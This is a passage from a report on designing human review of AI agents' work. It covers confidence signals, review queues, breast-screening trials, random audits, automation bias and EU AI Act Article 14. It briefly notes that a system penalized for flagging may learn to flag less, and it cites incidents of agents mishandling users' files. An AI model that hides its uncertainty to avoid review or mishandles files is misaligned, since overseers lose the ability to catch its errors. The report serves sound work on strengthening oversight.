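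Computing the exact best policy takes too much computation for a large group of tasks. The paper's alternative solves the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks, then adds up the extra delays from each pair sharing the person. If waiting for the person is the only option for both tasks in a pair, the less urgent one waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average, where $a$ is the fraction of the time the person is available. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a person who is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2.

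In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of that saving came from making good decisions for each agent separately, since a policy that did this while ignoring the other agents had a cost only about 1% higher than the paired method's. Coordinating the agents saved more when there were more tasks, reaching 12% with 48 tasks.

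The researchers also ran the policies with language-model agents on purchasing tasks. The agents made no errors, so the differences in cost came only from the timing of searches and questions. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, coordination reduced cost by 11% on average compared with the policy that ignored other agents. This saving varied greatly across the ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. In the other three settings, the saving was 2.5% or less.

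A script played the person and always answered correctly. The model also leaves out guessing and assumes that a person's availability in one period doesn't affect the next, although people often answer several questions in one sitting. Its results are most useful for designing the queue. Agents should keep working after they ask, and the software should let them withdraw questions they no longer need answered.

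A simpler approach is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), 76% of the requests from agents without a limit were clarifications, and most of the rest were suggestions. With a limit of one optional question, 94% were clarifications. The limit counted messages, so an agent could still combine several requests in one. Combined requests obtained 1.7 items per session with the limit and 2.1 without it. The share of clarifications rose mainly because the limit removed later requests, so the agents may have been asking their clarifying questions first anyway. A fixed limit would also block a necessary second question.

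### Breast screening: allocating readers by machine score

The largest tests of using a machine's score to allocate human attention come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The scores in these studies come from a separate system that rates how suspicious each image looks, rather than from an agent reporting doubt about its own work. Good results here therefore don't show that an agent's stated confidence would work as well.

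*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

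| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The last three rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group.

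The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes these results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

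The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating readers. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were told to call back nearly all women in the highest-scoring 1%. The marks and the callback instruction probably account for much of the increase in detection, since a second reader was already standard. Radiologists still read every image, so the trial supports giving low-scoring cases less attention but not leaving them unread.

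#### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites in a project called PRAIM. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose to use software that tagged the least suspicious images as "normal". The software also raised an alert if a radiologist passed an image it had rated highly suspicious.

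After adjusting for differences between the groups, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women called back for further tests. The adjustment matters because radiologists tended to use the software for examinations that looked normal. That selection makes PRAIM weaker evidence than a randomized trial, although it covers more women and more kinds of equipment.

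In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, but the tags did not change how many radiologists read each examination. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, they still found 20 cancers, or 1.3 per 10,000. The rate was 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where nobody saw the tags. The numbers are small and the groups differed, but a "normal" tag may have made some readers less careful.

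Eisemann and colleagues also used the recorded data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images, which were 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. However, radiologists who saw only the suspicious images might read them differently.

NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a larger trial to test whether most images need only one specialist. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. It has started recruiting and has no results yet.

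### What goes wrong over time

MASAI could count the cancers that screening missed because the researchers later learned which women had developed cancer. Operators of AI agents rarely get such follow-up data. If reviewers check only the outputs that the signals select, the operator learns nothing about errors in the rest. An agent that has become worse at its most confident work will look as good as before, because all the new review results come from outputs below the confidence threshold.

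#### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of the unreviewed outputs lets an operator estimate how many errors the signals miss. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week. The operator uses the signals to choose 300 for review, and reviewers find 60 errors in them. The other 700 go out unread. Reviewers then check a random 100 of those 700 and find 5 errors. Since they checked one in seven, the 700 probably contain about 35 errors. Using the signals therefore caught about 60 of 95 errors, or 63%, with 30% of the outputs reviewed. Reviewing a random 30% would have caught about 30% of the errors on average.

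The estimate is uncertain because five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate between 1.6% and 11.3%, or between 11 and 79 errors among the 700. Even at the upper end, the signals caught 43% of the errors, which is better than random selection. If reviewers overlook some errors, all of these counts are too low.

The operator should apply the same weights when using these records to correct confidence scores. Pooling the 400 checked outputs without weights gives an error rate of 16%, but the true rate is closer to 9.5%. The pooled figure is too high because the signals are designed to direct reviewers to outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

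Audits take time that a busy team may not have. In the earlier queue, adding one item every two hours would raise the mean wait from 54 to 114 minutes, because the reviewer was already close to full capacity. Setting aside hours for audits is safer than adding them to the queue, where they may not get done.

#### Thresholds that go out of date

The same threshold can also select different cases after a developer updates the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). A clinic that assigned two readers to every mammogram with a score of 10 would therefore double-read a different set of cases after the update.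 This change looks like an improvement, but another update could lower the scores of dangerous cases.

The operator should therefore run the old and new versions on the same past cases before switching, and choose a new threshold if the scores have changed. Between updates, the share of outputs above the threshold and the share with each tag can reveal a change in the incoming work without any review, but not an increase in the agent's errors at the same confidence. In Shaikh's simulation, for example, the review rate fell as accuracy got worse. Flags can also become rarer without the work improving, since a system penalized for flagging during training may learn to flag less.

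Audits can detect such changes, but not immediately. Suppose the usual error rate among unread outputs is 5%, and the operator audits 100 of them each week and investigates whenever 10 or more are wrong. False alarms will occur in about 3% of weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the audit has a 55% chance of triggering an investigation in any given week and a 91% chance of doing so within three weeks. An operator who cannot accept three weeks of extra errors needs larger audits.

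#### Low-priority items that never reach a reviewer

Strict priority works badly when there is more work than the reviewer can do. If unflagged arrivals in the earlier example rise from 7 to 9 an hour, 11 items arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 10. Flagged items still wait only about 7.5 minutes, so a manager who watches only those will see nothing wrong. The backlog of unflagged items grows by about one an hour, and their waits grow without limit.

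The operator can raise an item's priority the longer it waits, or reserve part of each day for the oldest items. Both make flagged items wait somewhat longer, and neither removes the backlog if the overload continues. The only lasting solutions are to add reviewers, reduce incoming work, or let some items through without review. If the software accepts any item that nobody has reviewed by a deadline, items get through without anyone choosing which ones. It is better to deliberately accept the items with the lowest benefit per minute of review and keep them in the random audits.

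## What reviewers do with the signals

A well-ordered queue helps only if reviewers catch the errors in the outputs they check. The calculations so far have mostly used a fixed rate for how often they do, and READY assumed that 90% of cases are right after review. That rate matters a great deal because people do most of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

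The rate can also change with what the reviewer sees. An accurate signal may not improve a reviewer's decisions, while a random one sometimes can, so operators have to measure a signal's effect on reviewers separately from its AUROC.

### Confidence as a number

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether showing people an AI's confidence score helps them decide when to follow it. In each of 40 trials, the 72 online participants read eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as 8 times out of 10.

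Without the score, participants followed the AI about equally often at every level of its confidence. With the score, they followed it more often when its confidence was above 80% and seemed to follow it slightly less often when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to follow the AI without seeing its prediction. The score therefore helped participants match their trust to the AI's confidence, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers.

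The likely reason is that the participants had little to add. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever a person and an AI disagree. If they disagree on a share $D$ of cases, and the AI is right on a share $a$ of those, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{AI}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{person}} = D\,a - D\,(1-a) = D\,(2a-1)$$

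If the AI is 10 percentage points more accurate than the person and they disagree on 30% of cases, $a$ is two thirds. In the experiment, people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so $a$ was always above one half, and following the AI was usually the better choice even when its confidence was low. Participants who saw the confidence score knew when to doubt the AI, but their own answers were no better in those cases.

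In a second experiment, nine participants saw a chart showing how each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. The chart improved neither trust nor accuracy, though an experiment this small could only have detected a large effect.

Participants in the main experiment also learned the right answer after every trial. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers show that people can learn through repeated experience to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. Someone who reviews agents' work may wait months to learn whether an accepted output was wrong, or never find out. An operator who wants reviewers to learn what a score means should tell them the outcomes.

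### What readers infer from the text

Many systems show no confidence score, so readers judge an answer by its wording. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 participants to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the confidence they computed from the models' token probabilities.

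The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.746 and 0.781. The participants, who saw only the answer and the model's usual explanation, scored between 0.589 and 0.602. The AUROC formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties, so if the researchers applied it literally, participants who kept using the same few round numbers would have scored somewhat too low. Even so, much of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach the participants.

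Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for this distinction was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A thorough account of an agent's reasoning therefore gives a reviewer only weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Participants' judgments in this subset were better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but their final answers on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Such readers could still be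 useful if they passed doubtful answers to an expert instead of trying to correct them.

#### Doubt in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, did find an improvement in accuracy. They gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt.

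| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording led to results significantly different from those with the AI that expressed no doubt. The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It worked by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers with doubt (75.7%) as on answers without it (73.6%). More caution was bound to help because the AI was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same phrases could lead people to reject correct answers.

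These participants could also search the internet, and those in the first-person group did so for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. Participants in the two earlier studies had little to rely on beyond their own knowledge. This contrast suggests that a doubt signal improves decisions mainly when reviewers have the time and means to check further. Even with internet access, the first-person group did no better than people who had no AI.

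### When the system declines to answer

An operator can also withhold an AI's doubtful answer and defer to the reviewer, who decides alone. Simulations of this design usually assume that people then work as they would without an AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 online participants, who looked for animals in 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The participants did not know that an AI had deferred on all 80. The researchers varied whether a message mentioned the deferral and whether it gave the AI's prediction.

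People's accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but the study did not measure time or effort. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The predictions did harm because wrong ones had more influence than right ones. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had classified incorrectly, so showing predictions would help overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of the deferred images (8.7 / 13.8). The researchers had chosen test images so that the AI was right on half of them. It was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so showing predictions in normal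 use would probably still do harm, but less than in the test.

#### Deferral on part of a case

A clinical study had less favourable results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. Each condition needs its own treatment, so the AI scored each one separately. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

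The table covers only the conditions on which the system would defer.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for the others, but this comparison was exploratory and the groups also differed in age and training.

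The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with them. The study also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of them.

An agent's report can create the same problem if it states three findings and leaves a fourth blank because the agent was unsure. A reader may think the agent found nothing. Adding a label such as "not assessed" and requiring an entry from the reviewer would make the gap harder to overlook, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test either.

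### Professionals checking code and clinical advice

Programmers who check AI-written code often fail to see that their checks are inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their detection rate varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers take similar shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its unit tests.

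*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at some point in a program. They judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Poor explanations raised their confidence and multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 0.58, which would lower an accuracy of 60% to about 47%. So an operator who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn little about whether they have found the errors.

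A better display of an agent's work does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the record of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

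Signals that point to a specific place may do better. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with code suggestions in which some tokens were highlighted. They worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens a programmer would most likely edit. Highlighting tokens with low model probability was no better than no highlighting. Participants also pointed out that highlights can't mark what the model left out.

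#### Physicians

People can gain a lot from AI advice even when they follow some bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, whether correct or incorrect, when they judged that a cited source supported it. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with such support and 34% without it. They resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time with support and 92% without it. If those differences held in every case, a supporting citation would help overall only if the model had more than about four chances to correct a physician for every three chances to mislead one. However, the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive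 because they already found the answer convincing.

Physicians seem more likely to trust an agent's conclusion when they trust its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in 265 cases and ranked its final plan first in 58% of them. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they ranked its plan first only once. They also trusted some incorrect plans and distrusted some correct ones.

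These studies of professionals mostly varied the advice, the explanation or the layout. There still seem to be no experiments that give professionals an agent's finished work with and without a confidence score or an exception tag. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that evidence is limited even on the more basic question of how reviewers' approval of AI-written code differs from their approval of colleagues' code.

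### How sorting changes reviewers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The second error is the main danger when an operator uses a signal to sort work, because the operator can mistake the lack of a flag for approval.

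#### Less care with unflagged work

The best evidence that signals can make reviewers less careful comes from research on settings other than AI agents. In the German breast-screening study, "normal" tags may have made some radiologists less careful. In a review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to how people divide their attention. On that account, some loss of care is normal when attention is directed elsewhere.

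In Kim and colleagues' study, marking some answers as uncertain did not appear to make people trust the others more. People in the first-person group agreed with 79.5% of the answers that expressed no doubt, about the same as the 80.9% in the group that never saw doubt, though the comparison is imprecise.

Reviewers of agents' code may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approvals rose while comments fell by 28%, and that the two changes tended to occur in the same reviewers. The researchers favour habit as the explanation because they expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more but still inspect closely. But such reviewers might sensibly spend less time on an agent's work, so the argument is not conclusive. Counting the errors that the reviewers in the study missed would help settle the question.

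The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A review screen that takes one click to approve but a long form to reject would probably discourage rejections in the same way.

#### A queue of difficult cases

The cases that are hardest for an agent are often hard for people too. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants who did not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the deferred images that the AI had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had classified wrongly, which is chance level. Individual volunteers who had labelled ordinary images from the same cameras were right about 96% of the time. The two groups were different people, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it shows why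 an operator should not assume that reviewers will be as accurate on a queue of hard cases as they are on ordinary work.

There is less evidence about fatigue. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), but each saw only nine cases. No one appears to have tested how a full day of an agent's hardest cases affects reviewers. An operator could compare reviewers' error rates early and late in a shift, and random audits would give reviewers some ordinary cases as well.

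#### Flags that people stop reading

False alarms are a common reason why people stop using an automated aid, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For agents, most of the evidence concerns requests for permission:

- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.
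- Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

These are survey answers, interviews and incident reports, so they can't show how many false flags it takes before people stop paying attention. But that loss of attention could outweigh the benefit of flagging more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A strict rule flags 60 outputs, including 30 of the errors, and a looser one flags 200, including 40. If reviewers properly check 90% of the strict rule's flags but only 60% of the looser rule's, they catch 27 errors with the strict rule and 24 with the looser one.

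### Choosing what to display

Similar expressions of confidence can have very different effects on reviewers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after each of many phrases, and found rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". An operator who lets a model choose its own wording therefore has little control over how reviewers respond. A short fixed list of phrases, each tied to a measured error rate, would be safer.

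There is less evidence about labels that name the reason for a flag. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts and notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing, while some designs explain why an action is risky. The paper does not measure how well people decide with each design.

| Display | What researchers tested | Result |
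|---|---|---|
| Number | Confidence as a frequency (Zhang and colleagues) | Better-placed trust, no gain in accuracy |
| Band | Interviews about code highlights (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*) | Programmers disliked very fine gradations; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Words | First-person doubt (Kim and colleagues) | Less agreement with the AI, more correct answers |
| Named reason | No experiment, only a comparison of designs (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*) | Unknown |
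| Evidence | Citations (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | More reliance on both right and wrong advice |
| AI answer hidden | Deferral without a prediction (Bondi and colleagues) | Higher accuracy than with the prediction |

The experiments used different tasks and people, so the table can't be used to rank the displays. It does show that displays need to present evidence carefully. A link to a source is useful only if the reviewer opens it and looks for a conflict. Putting the evidence before the conclusion might encourage that, but none of these experiments tested that order directly.

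Another option is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it helped, because all participants made their own prediction first. The order may matter less for experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or second opinion.

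If reviewers must commit to a judgment first, a clinician has to repeat the agent's whole audit and saves no time. Asking for a commitment on only the decisive step would take less time. In the earlier kidney example, the specialist could choose the baseline reading before seeing what verdict each choice would produce.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on what the system produces. The article does not prescribe a confidence score or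 any other particular display.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, including credit and recruitment. The later one applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

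Awareness may not be enough to prevent the errors. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to confirm before continuing that a deferral expressed no opinion and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatments. To test whether oversight works, a provider could give reviewers a queue that includes known errors and count how many they catch with each display.
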